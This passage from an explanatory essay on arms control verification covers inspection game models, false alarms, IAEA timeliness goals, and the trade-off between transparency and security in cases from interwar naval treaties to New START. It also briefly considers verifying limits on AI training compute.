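If the prize is decisive, monitoring that comes too late may therefore not protect an agreement, however reliable it is. Slowing breakout also helps. If λ falls from 0.1 to 0.02, late detection can protect an agreement when the prize is 200, provided q is at least 29%.

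Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, derive a general condition of this kind for a state that might arm and another that monitors it. In the notation used here, the agreement deters secret arming if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + q(1-\lambda)]\,S \ \ge\ \delta\lambda\,(W-P) - k.$$

S is the surplus from the agreement, meaning what the two states together would lose if it collapsed. P is what the arming state would get after a collapse, and k is the cost of one period of arming. The left side is what the cheater risks losing, either because the other state detects the arming or because a successful breakout reveals it. The right side is what the cheater hopes to gain.

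Coe and Vaynman also prove that, if inspections carried no military cost, some level of detection short of certainty would always be enough. The example with a prize of 200 gives a different result because it lacks two of their assumptions. First, they let the monitoring state pay its rival to comply. If it handed over 1 of its 3 in every period, a q of about 67% would be enough, and it would still keep 2 per period, compared with 1 under mutual arming. Second, they assume periods so short that a cheater has little chance of success before the other side can react. This second assumption fails for a technology that arrives in one leap. With λ at 0.1, even the largest payment the monitoring state could afford can't offset a prize above about 390.

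The condition also affects how strict an agreement should be. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when the other side has none. A state with more nuclear expertise needs closer monitoring, since its secret programme would probably succeed sooner.

### Why inspectors and cheats both gamble

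So far q has been a fixed number. In practice, inspectors have limited staff and choose when to look, and a state that wants to cheat tries to guess when they will. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) trace the subject to arms control studies in the 1960s. The subject now also covers auditing and pollution control.

Here is a simple version, with the inspector's payoff first.

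| | State complies | State cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | −1, 0 | −1, −6 |
| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |

The inspector loses 1 by visiting, but a visit catches any cheating before it does harm. If the state cheats and the inspector stays away, the inspector loses 10 and the state gains 4. A state caught cheating loses 6.

No pair of definite choices is stable. If the inspector always visits, the state complies, and then the visits are a waste. If the inspector therefore stays away, the state cheats, and then a visit is worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, which means that each side chooses at random with particular probabilities. Each must leave the other with nothing to gain from either choice:

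- The inspector visits 40% of the time. Cheating then earns the state 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0, the same as complying.
- The state cheats 10% of the time. Staying away then costs the inspector 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as a visit.

If the penalty rises from 6 to 16, the state still cheats 10% of the time, because its rate of cheating depends only on the inspector's payoffs, which have not changed. The inspector now visits only 20% of the time, because with a heavier penalty, fewer visits are enough to offset the temptation to cheat. Kirstein reached a similar result for doping in sport, where a heavier punishment did not make athletes more likely to comply.

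The result changes if the inspector keeps the fine. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, modelled ticket checks on public transport in Munich. In the model, a higher fine reduces both checks and fare dodging, and the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine. Avenhaus reports that the real figures came close. The model also predicts that fines cover the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. One reason Avenhaus gives is that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time.

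#### Better detection, fewer inspections

Suppose that in the original table a visit catches a cheat only half the time. The inspector then has to visit 80% of the time to keep the state from preferring to cheat. If better equipment makes detection certain, visits fall back to 40%. In both cases a cheat has a 40% chance of getting caught. The inspector therefore uses verification technology less often as it improves, which Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, describes as one of several paradoxes of information.

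Whether better equipment reduces cheating depends on its cost. If a visit still costs 1, cheating drops from 20% to 10%. If it costs 2, cheating stays at 20%, and if it costs 3, cheating rises to 30%. Better detection also doesn't necessarily make an agreement more likely, because a state that would have signed hoping to cheat may now refuse.

#### Committing to inspect

An inspector can do better by announcing a rate of visits and sticking to it. With the original table and certain detection, if the inspector commits to a rate slightly above 40%, the state's best choice is always to comply, and the inspector's average loss falls from 1 to about 0.4. But once the state complies, every visit looks like a waste, so the inspector is tempted to skip some. A treaty that fixes the number of visits, or an agency with its own budget, makes the promise easier to keep.

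This may partly explain why most real states behave better than the ordinary equilibrium predicts. *Inspector Leadership* notes that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, although many may never have wanted to cheat.

Melvin Dresher's 1962 game, which von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises, spreads the contest between inspector and state over several periods. In its smallest version, the inspector has one visit to use in two periods, and the state can see when the visit is used. The state gains 1 if it cheats successfully and loses 1 if it is caught. The inspector should visit in the first period one time in three. If the state cheats at once, it gains 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/3 on average. If it waits, it gains 1 whenever the inspector has already used the visit, which is also 1/3 on average. Von Stengel finds that when the inspector commits to such a schedule,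 the state complies as long as any visits remain, so the danger comes when it can see that none are left.

### False alarms

Monitoring can also report cheating that hasn't happened. Let α be the chance per period of a false alarm when both states comply, and q the chance of an alarm when one cheats. If every alarm leads both states to arm for good, the threshold in the first example becomes

$$q \ge \frac{1}{9} + 2\alpha.$$

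Each percentage point of false alarms adds two points to the detection required. One is needed because a state that complies can still be punished, and the other because an agreement that will eventually collapse by mistake is worth less, so a state has less to lose by cheating. With a false alarm rate α of 5%, the detection probability q must be at least 21%. The agreement then lasts 20 periods on average, and its value to each state drops from 30 to 23.8.

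A second check can recover most of this loss. Suppose two independent tests each detect cheating 60% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If the states act only when both tests are positive, detection falls to 36%, which is still well above the threshold. False alarms fall to 0.25%, the agreement lasts 400 periods on average, and its value rises to 29.6. However, the second test takes time, which a cheater close to breakout can use.

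Most methods can detect more cheating only by raising more false alarms. In Avenhaus's arms control version of the game, false alarms hurt both sides. If the inspector decides each time whether to look, full compliance is not an equilibrium, because the inspector would have no reason to look at a state that always complied, and the state would then have no reason to comply. If the inspector always looks and announces in advance how readily it will raise an alarm, it can pick the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters cheating. The state then complies, even though it will sometimes face a false accusation.

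American officials wanted verification of Soviet compliance to produce unambiguous evidence. O'Neill argues in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that this is the wrong test. Suppose a poor system catches 40% of cheating and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when the rival complies. If the rival cheats half the time, an alarm means an 80% chance that it has cheated. Now suppose a better system catches 90% of cheating, with a 5% false alarm rate, and this deters the rival from cheating more than 5% of the time. An alarm then means a 49% chance of cheating, which is about as ambiguous as evidence can be. The better system prevents far more cheating, but governments face harder decisions when an alarm comes.

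### Warning time and response time

A high chance of detection is of little use if detection comes the day before breakout. Two ways of modelling delay lead to different advice. Rothenstein and Zamir, in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, let the inspector's loss grow steadily with the time between a violation and its detection, so each day of earlier detection is worth the same. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses a critical time, after which detection no longer serves the agreement's purpose. The second model fits breakout better, since the last day before breakout can matter more than all the earlier ones.

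Warning time is the time left between detection and breakout. It has to be at least as long as the response time, which covers confirming the evidence, deciding what to do and doing it. Suppose inspectors visit once a month, each visit has a 50% chance of finding a violation, a response takes two months, and a state starts cheating just after a visit. If the state needs a year to reach breakout, ten visits come early enough, and the chance of detecting the violation in time is 99.9%. If it needs six months, four visits come early enough and the chance is 94%. If it needs three months, only one does and the chance is 50%. If it needs less than three months, none do. Shortening the response by a month would allow one more visit to come early enough.

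Unpredictable visits help against very fast breakout. A state that needs ten days to break out can always do so between regular monthly visits. If visits come at random, at an average of one every 30 days, the chance that one falls within those ten days is 28%. The other side would still need to respond before the ten days ended.

#### The nuclear standard

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to turn these ideas into working rules. It inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It defines conversion time as the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

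An earlier edition of the glossary also set goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes these goals and argues that they are too slow.

| Material | Conversion time | Earlier detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds and mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
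| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, a state could finish making bomb parts before inspectors were due to detect that any material was missing. Cochran supports the shortest estimate of how long this takes by citing the Hiroshima bomb, whose last uranium parts took Los Alamos nine days or less to make in 1945. Even a detection goal of ten days would leave no time for diplomacy, or for the inspection agency's staff to write a report and its governing board to refer the matter to the United Nations Security Council. Cochran adds that limited resources and reluctant member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

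However, the conversion times describe a worst case. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built and tested everything except the nuclear parts, and it leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the bomb. Most states would take longer, and the earlier preparations might give them away. The glossary also calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", which is a reason to be cautious about the percentages in all these models.

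Some plants are hard to monitor even with frequent visits. Operators of a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel cannot measure its material exactly, and Cochran puts the usual discrepancy at 0.5 to 1% of what passes through. In a small plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, that is 4 to 8 kg of plutonium, up to a full significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times as large. A state could also take over a declared enrichment plant openly and use it to make weapons material. Inspectors would notice at once, but there might be very little time to respond. For such plants, an agreement that limits what a state may build or store gives more warning time than one that only adds inspections.

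### Who punishes a cheat

All the thresholds above assume that detection leads to punishment. The IAEA can report a violation but has no means to punish it, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action there. In an agreement between two rivals, the victim has to punish the cheater itself, which hurts the victim too. In the first example, punishment leaves both sides with a payoff of 1 instead of 3, so after a breach both would gain by forgiving and starting again. If a rival expects to be forgiven, the risk of detection won't deter it from cheating.

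Good detection makes shorter punishments possible, and these are easier to believe in. In the first example, if detection is certain, two periods of arming are enough to deter cheating. The punishment has to last three periods if the chance of detection, q, is 50%, eight periods if it is 20%, and forever if it is 11%.

Punishment must also stop the forbidden programme. Suppose sanctions reduce a caught cheater's payoff to 1 per period but let it keep trying for breakout, with the same 10% chance of success each period. If breakout is worth 50, the punished state's expected total is 28.9, barely less than the 30 it would get by complying. Even certain detection then fails to deter cheating, whereas a detection probability q of 23% was enough when punishment ended the programme.

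In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can credibly threaten only what it would be willing to do after the agreement collapsed. If it would tolerate its rival's arming rather than fight or arm in response, its rival knows this and won't believe a harsher threat. The threat is even weaker after breakout, because the newly armed state would do better in a war than before. In the model, the other side therefore makes larger concessions to keep the peace, and those concessions are part of what makes breakout attractive.

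A state can rely less on such threats if it keeps the ability to rearm quickly, so that a rival's breakout would bring only a short advantage. If this cut the value of breakout from 200 to 100, late detection could work again if q were at least 51%. But the same ability also lets that state break out faster, which its rival has to worry about. If both states keep it and λ doubles to 0.2 as a result, even certain detection is again not quite enough.

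## Why states refuse the inspections that would reassure their rivals

A state that is not arming would often gain by proving it, because its rival would then have less reason to arm or attack. Inspectors should be able to provide that proof by visiting factories and bases, even though they cannot inspect a government's intentions. Yet states have usually refused inspections, including some states with nothing forbidden to hide. Coe and Vaynman attribute these refusals to a "transparency-security trade-off", in which access that proves a state is complying can also help its rival defeat it.

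### Two conditions that can conflict

In the model, state A monitors and state B might arm. They dispute something valuable, and each period runs as follows.

1. A either takes costly action against B or offers it a share of what they dispute. The action could be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of A's own.
2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
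3. If B accepts, it can arm in secret at a cost of k. It succeeds with probability λ, and A then learns of the new weapon at once.
4. If B arms and fails, A finds out with probability q, which is higher if B is open.

If conflict breaks out while B is open, A may do better, and B worse, than if B had stayed closed.

Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100 over all future periods, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Without an agreement, A attacks at once, which leaves A with 50 and B with 35 and destroys the other 15. B can give up 1.8 to arm secretly for one period, with a 20% chance of success. Success would raise B's total to 85.

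An agreement without inspections has to meet the condition from the previous section:

$$\delta\,[\lambda + q(1-\lambda)]\,S \ \ge\ \delta\lambda\,(W-P) - k.$$

Here S, the surplus from the agreement, is the 15 that conflict would destroy. W, the value of breakout to B, is 85, and P, what B would get if the agreement collapsed, is 35, so q must be at least 42%. If A's spies and satellites have only a 20% chance of detecting cheating, B would cheat, so the two can agree only if B lets inspectors in.

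Openness then adds a second condition. A could now attack with the help of what its inspectors have learned. B could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 43 to it: a 20% chance of 85 and an 80% chance of 35, less 2 for the cost of arming. (The cost is 2 and not 1.8 because B pays it a period before the results arrive.) The agreement has to give each state at least as much as it could get by breaking it, so

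$$F + \lambda W + (1-\lambda)P - \frac{k}{\delta} \ \le\ T,$$

where F is what A would get by attacking while B is open and T is the total of 100. F was 50 before the inspections, so it can rise by at most 7. If inspectors learn anything more valuable than that, A would rather use it than keep the agreement.

The next table shows the effect of more revealing inspections. The first column gives the military advantage A gains for every ten percentage points that inspections add to A's own 20%.

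| Advantage to A per ten points | Least q that deters B | Highest q that is safe for B | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 100% | Possible |
| 1 | 46% | 90% | Possible |
| 2 | 53% | 55% | Just possible |
| 3 | 63% | 43% | Impossible |

In the last row, no level of access works, because B would cheat if q were below 63% and A would attack if q were above 43%. The minimum q needed to keep B from cheating rises down the table because a state that could do well by attacking leaves its rival a smaller share of the benefits of peace, which makes breakout more tempting to the rival.

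In Coe and Vaynman's model, refusing inspectors is not evidence of a secret, because without an agreement everyone knows B will arm. B stays closed only to protect itself in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman also extend the model to two states that can both arm and both monitor, where a severe trade-off for either one is enough to prevent an agreement.

The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors have to visit more places and look more closely. It is also worse when the weapons are near other secrets. Inspectors can check a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium at a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning that material into bombs they might need access to many military bases, because the necessary explosives tests look like ordinary ones. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal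 with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and sent inspectors to check. Iraq obstructed them for years, although it had suspended the programmes by 1996. It planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

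American intelligence could not determine the state of Iraq's weapons programmes from outside. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and most of its biological programme came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Any agreement therefore needed very intrusive inspections. But the United States was also trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and he lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, so a search for weapons could also reveal where he was and how he was protected.

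Much of the evidence comes from a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places connected with his security. Koblentz found no support for the common view that Saddam stayed vague to deter Iran. Saddam could have wanted both to protect himself and to deter Iran, though. He refused to remove all doubt because doing so might encourage an attack, and that is hard to explain by palace security alone.

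The Iraq case is good evidence about why a state with little to hide might refuse inspectors, but much weaker evidence for Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 with the right to enter the palaces and found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons, yet the United States invaded four months later. American officials also mostly failed to see what Saddam was afraid of and took his obstruction as a sign of guilt, whereas in the model A knows exactly how much openness would harm B.

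### Why the naval treaties covered battleships

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but not their armies or air forces. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 capped the ships' size, total tonnage and guns without providing for inspections, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s.

The powers could do without inspections because a battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, so spies and newspapers would report a new one long before it was ready to fight. The British Admiralty advised in 1932 that nobody needed inspectors to count ships or measure guns. A navy might conceal a little extra tonnage, but the Admiralty expected others to notice any large excess. In the model's terms, q was high without any cooperation and λ was low.

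Armies and air forces were much harder to check from outside. Conscription gave a country a large reserve of trained men in civilian jobs, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with this. The Allies had supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and Britain and France thought it had worked. But Britain would not accept the same treatment. Some of its stocks of war material were so low that the Admiralty considered the shortage tolerable only while other countries did not know about it. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

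This evidence is stronger than what governments say in public, because much of it comes from officials writing or speaking to each other. Coe and Vaynman also looked for evidence that governments had limited battleships because they were offensive weapons, and found little. However, Britain's worry fits their model only loosely, because in the model inspections hurt a state by helping the inspecting side to fight it. Ministers were thinking partly of France, a friendly country that Britain had promised in 1925 to defend against German attack. If French inspectors had seen how few weapons Britain had in store, they would have realized the promise was a bluff, and it would no longer have reassured France.

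### What the superpowers would not show each other

In a 1951 study, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also put more American secrets at risk, and it tried to work out which side would learn more. American analysts concluded in 1963 that the Soviet government mainly feared that inspectors would identify targets for an attack on its forces. In 1959 the Soviet Union had agreed to inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect, so its refusals elsewhere were not simply a matter of principle.

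American demands for access were not always sincere. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe to allow at home, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and look bad. Public negotiating positions are therefore poor evidence of what either side would have accepted.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory by comparing two attempts to limit long-range missiles. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspectors to verify it. The Soviet Union rejected the inspectors, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either. SALT I, signed in 1972, succeeded without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit reconnaissance satellites, which could photograph missile silos but not the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited launchers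 instead.

Better satellites only partly explain why the superpowers agreed to limit missiles in 1972 but not in 1964. Satellites had already shown by 1961 that the missile gap was imaginary. A freeze in 1964 would also have locked in a large American lead, which the Soviet Union had erased by 1972. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points to a third change. In the early 1960s military missiles and space rockets used similar launch pads, but by the 1970s the missiles were in silos at isolated sites and were much easier to identify.

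The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, included inspections because satellites could lose track of these small missiles on their mobile launchers. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections at any time and in any place, which the Soviet Union refused. As agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. They might see stealth and radar technology, or demand entry to places unrelated to missiles, such as a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no inspections at all. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections that revealed less.

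Soviet leaders came to accept inspections partly because they decided that their army opposed them to protect itself. In a 1986 debate about inspecting conventional forces, Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the general staff, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians outvoted him. Coe and Vaynman argue that the politicians had come to see inspections as embarrassing for the army but not dangerous for the country. Officials in the same government can therefore disagree about how severe the trade-off is.

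#### Almost 40% of all arming

Coe and Vaynman calculate from a dataset of national military capabilities that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, after adjusting for inflation. The figure doesn't measure how much of this spending the trade-off caused. States would have spent some of the money on armed forces under any agreement, and other obstacles, such as the Soviet wish to catch up, affected the same negotiations. The trade-off did arise in some of the largest arms races in history, but these cases can't establish how often it was decisive, because Coe and Vaynman chose three varied settings rather than a random sample of failed agreements.

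### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Nearly all military technology has civilian uses, but states have managed to limit only some of it. Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference by two features. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much inspectors will see beyond what they need to check. They studied 24 technologies and divided some into periods, which gave 29 cases.

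| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles (2 cases): long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Inspections reveal a lot, but states often don't need them (16 cases): warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need inspections, but these reveal little else (6 cases): nuclear and chemical technology | "Dead zone" (5 cases): cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970 |

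Nuclear technology shows that states can agree to close inspection when it reveals little about the rest of their military. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so satellites alone cannot verify how it is being used. But an inspector inside the plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from nuclear plants, but they did not raise wider military risks. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow check that West Germany was not building a bomb.

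Limits on space weapons became harder to verify as the technology developed. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell what most Soviet satellites were for, and a 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Armed forces and businesses had also come to depend on satellites for many purposes. The superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 and failed to agree each time. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American space shuttle, and the Americans could find no acceptable way to prove that it was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban, and that the disclosures needed for verification might create unacceptable risks.

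The anti-satellite talks fit the theory closely, but the 29 cases together are weaker evidence than their number might suggest. Vaynman and Volpe themselves judged both the technologies and the outcomes, and they acknowledge that several cases neither support nor contradict the theory, sometimes because states had little interest in a limit. States also partly choose where to draw the line between civilian and military use. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but this might have harmed their economies too much.

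### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Biology is about as hard to monitor as any technology because a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, as Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*. The building that houses the fermenter may also hold valuable commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

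The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly using a civilian pharmaceutical organisation as cover. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but had no proof, and they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. Russia admitted the violation in 1992.

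By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, an agreement without inspections works only if each side can see enough from outside to judge whether the other is complying. The Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention supports this, but it does not explain why other states signed a ban they could not check. The United States had little to lose because it had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, having decided that a country with nuclear weapons did not need them. States may sign an unverifiable treaty if they would have complied with it anyway, so a signature is weak evidence that a ban restrains everyone.

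The discovery of the Soviet biological weapons programme did not persuade governments to accept inspections. In 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring, mainly to protect its research on defence against biological attack, according to a history of the programme that Coe and Vaynman quote. Negotiators then spent several years on a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and receive visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would endanger its defence research and companies' trade secrets.

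Those two complaints match the last row of this section's first table, where the access a state can safely allow is less than the access needed to deter cheating. Daley cautions that the talks also failed because of ordinary politics, including disputes over export controls. Arguing that inspections are both too weak and too intrusive is also convenient for a government that does not want a treaty.

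### Three inspections or seven

Domestic politics is another explanation for failed agreements. According to Daley's summary of her work, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher has argued that monitoring technology does not determine how much verification is enough. Scientists can estimate how often instruments will miss a violation, but politicians decide what risk to accept, and opponents of an agreement can always ask for more certainty.

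The main example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union objected that compulsory visits would be a cover for espionage. By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven, but they never agreed on a number or on procedures. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, where verification would have required inspectors.

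Science could have settled only part of the matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 50 ambiguous tremors a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose at random which to visit. Three visits would give a 28% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would give 55%. Whether 28% is enough depends on what a state could gain from secret tests and what would happen if inspectors caught it.

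Opponents of a ban also pointed out that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. The method was real, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces such a test would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, and supporters stressed the difficulty of the work and the risk of getting caught.

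Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes matter only because inspections are dangerous. If inspections were safe, each government could accept whatever access the most suspicious faction on the other side demanded. This reply is convincing when critics sincerely fear cheating, but less so when they want to keep testing and use verification as an excuse, because no amount of access would satisfy them. The trade-off also does little to explain the gap in 1963 between three inspections a year and seven, since a government that could tolerate three foreign inspections would probably not have exposed much more by allowing seven.

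The INF negotiations offer evidence that both security risks and domestic politics shape what inspections states will accept. American officials reduced their demands for access when the Soviet Union looked ready to agree, which suggests that even suspicious officials want less access when they fear for their own secrets. But the Soviet position changed after political leaders overruled the generals. Security risks and domestic politics are therefore hard to treat as rival causes, since politics affects which risks a government takes seriously.

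### When better analysis also helps spies

In an earlier article, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman argues that whether better technology makes agreements easier to verify depends on how the technology works. Better observation satellites help, because a rival would use them with or without an agreement. A sensor inside a weapons plant helps only if the inspected state can confirm what the sensor collects. Technology that makes weapons easier to hide makes agreements harder, because inspectors need more access.

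Daley applies this reasoning to a possible agreement on artificial intelligence, under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing. In a training run, an AI model learns from data. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in their dead zone, because only the computer code might show whether a system is military. Daley sees somewhat better prospects for monitoring computing power, since a large training run needs thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity.

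To check such an agreement, a monitor might ask for records of how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. A rival could use the same records to work out how fast the country can assemble computing power and which sites do national security work. Better analysis software would reveal more about these secrets as well as about compliance. Even a series of statements confirming only that a company had stayed within the limit might reveal the timing of its experiments. The inspected state also has to consider what future software could find in records that its rival has kept.

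Daley expects these effects to reinforce each other. Fear of spying leads a state to release less data, which makes its rival less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. A better monitoring system could therefore make agreement harder to reach.

The first example in this section shows that this outcome is possible but not inevitable. Suppose inspections give A an advantage of 2 for every ten percentage points of detection, which makes an agreement just possible. If better software mostly helps A to spy and raises that advantage to 3, an agreement becomes impossible. If the software mostly helps A to detect cheating and lowers the advantage to 1, an agreement becomes much easier to reach. If A could use the software on its own satellite pictures to raise its unaided chance of detection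 from 20% to 42%, the two states would need no inspections.

Daley doesn't measure which effect is larger for AI. Cheats can also use better technology, for example to divide a training run among several companies or countries. And as training methods become more efficient, a run below the limit might produce a system as capable as those the limit was meant to catch, which better detection of large runs would not prevent.

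## Ways to verify compliance while revealing less

Negotiators can ease the conflict between proof and secrecy by choosing carefully what to limit and how to check it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, says an ideal scheme would show one side that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. Arms control treaties have never fully managed this. They have combined several methods, starting with those that need no permission.

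### Watching from outside

National technical means are satellites, seismometers and other monitoring that needs no permission from the monitored state. The two SALT agreements of 1972, one on long-range missiles and one on missile defences, relied only on these for verification. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. The two sides gave up little secrecy by making these promises, because satellites were already photographing both countries.

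Satellites are best at finding things that are large and slow to build. In 1983 the United States used them to find a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the Soviet Union, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow radars that warn of missile attack. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The United States had years to protest before the radar could operate, but it could not establish the radar's purpose from photographs of the outside.

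### Lists and counting rules

Verifying a limit on warheads takes more than satellites, because a missile with one warhead looks the same from above as a missile with ten. Negotiators first dealt with this through counting rules, which count each weapon according to something the other side can observe. Under SALT II, signed in 1979, once a side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, however many warheads it carried.

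New START, the American–Russian treaty signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted the actual number of warheads on each missile but counted every bomber as one warhead. A side with 50 bombers able to carry 16 weapons each would have added 50 to its total instead of 800. This rule made the total inaccurate, but it meant inspectors did not need to count the bombs and cruise missiles in storage.

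The two sides also exchanged data twice a year, listing their missiles, launchers and bombers with locations and identifying numbers, and told each other when they moved one. Such a list can help an enemy choose targets, though satellites had already found the silos and bases. It also makes cheating riskier, because a missile found anywhere else is evidence of a violation. But the data are only claims, and a state can leave weapons out.

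### Inspections with quotas

Inspectors test the claims by visiting a small sample of sites at short notice. The INF Treaty of 1987 allowed each side 20 such visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. New START allowed 18 a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage and repair sites.

Under New START, inspectors visiting a missile base chose a missile, and the host opened its nose. Covers hid the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The inspectors could use a radiation detector to check any object that the host said was not a warhead. Both sides wanted a quota on visits because inspectors also saw something of the base and its routines.

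A small quota of inspections is enough to catch large violations. If each of 18 visits checked one entry on a list at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry would be 85% with 10% of the entries false, but 17% with 1% false. Accepting the lower chance of catching small violations was a reasonable bargain, because a few extra warheads matter little to a country that faces 1,550. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, and inspectors did not count them.

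#### The end of New START

Verification under New START ended years before the treaty and its limits expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia also halted the data exchanges in 2023, though both sides said they were still keeping to the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

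Nothing has replaced it. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) adds that there is no agreed successor that includes China. The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos and submarines by satellite. They have much less evidence about how many warheads each missile carries, and could add warheads to existing missiles faster than they could build new missiles.

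### At the factory gate

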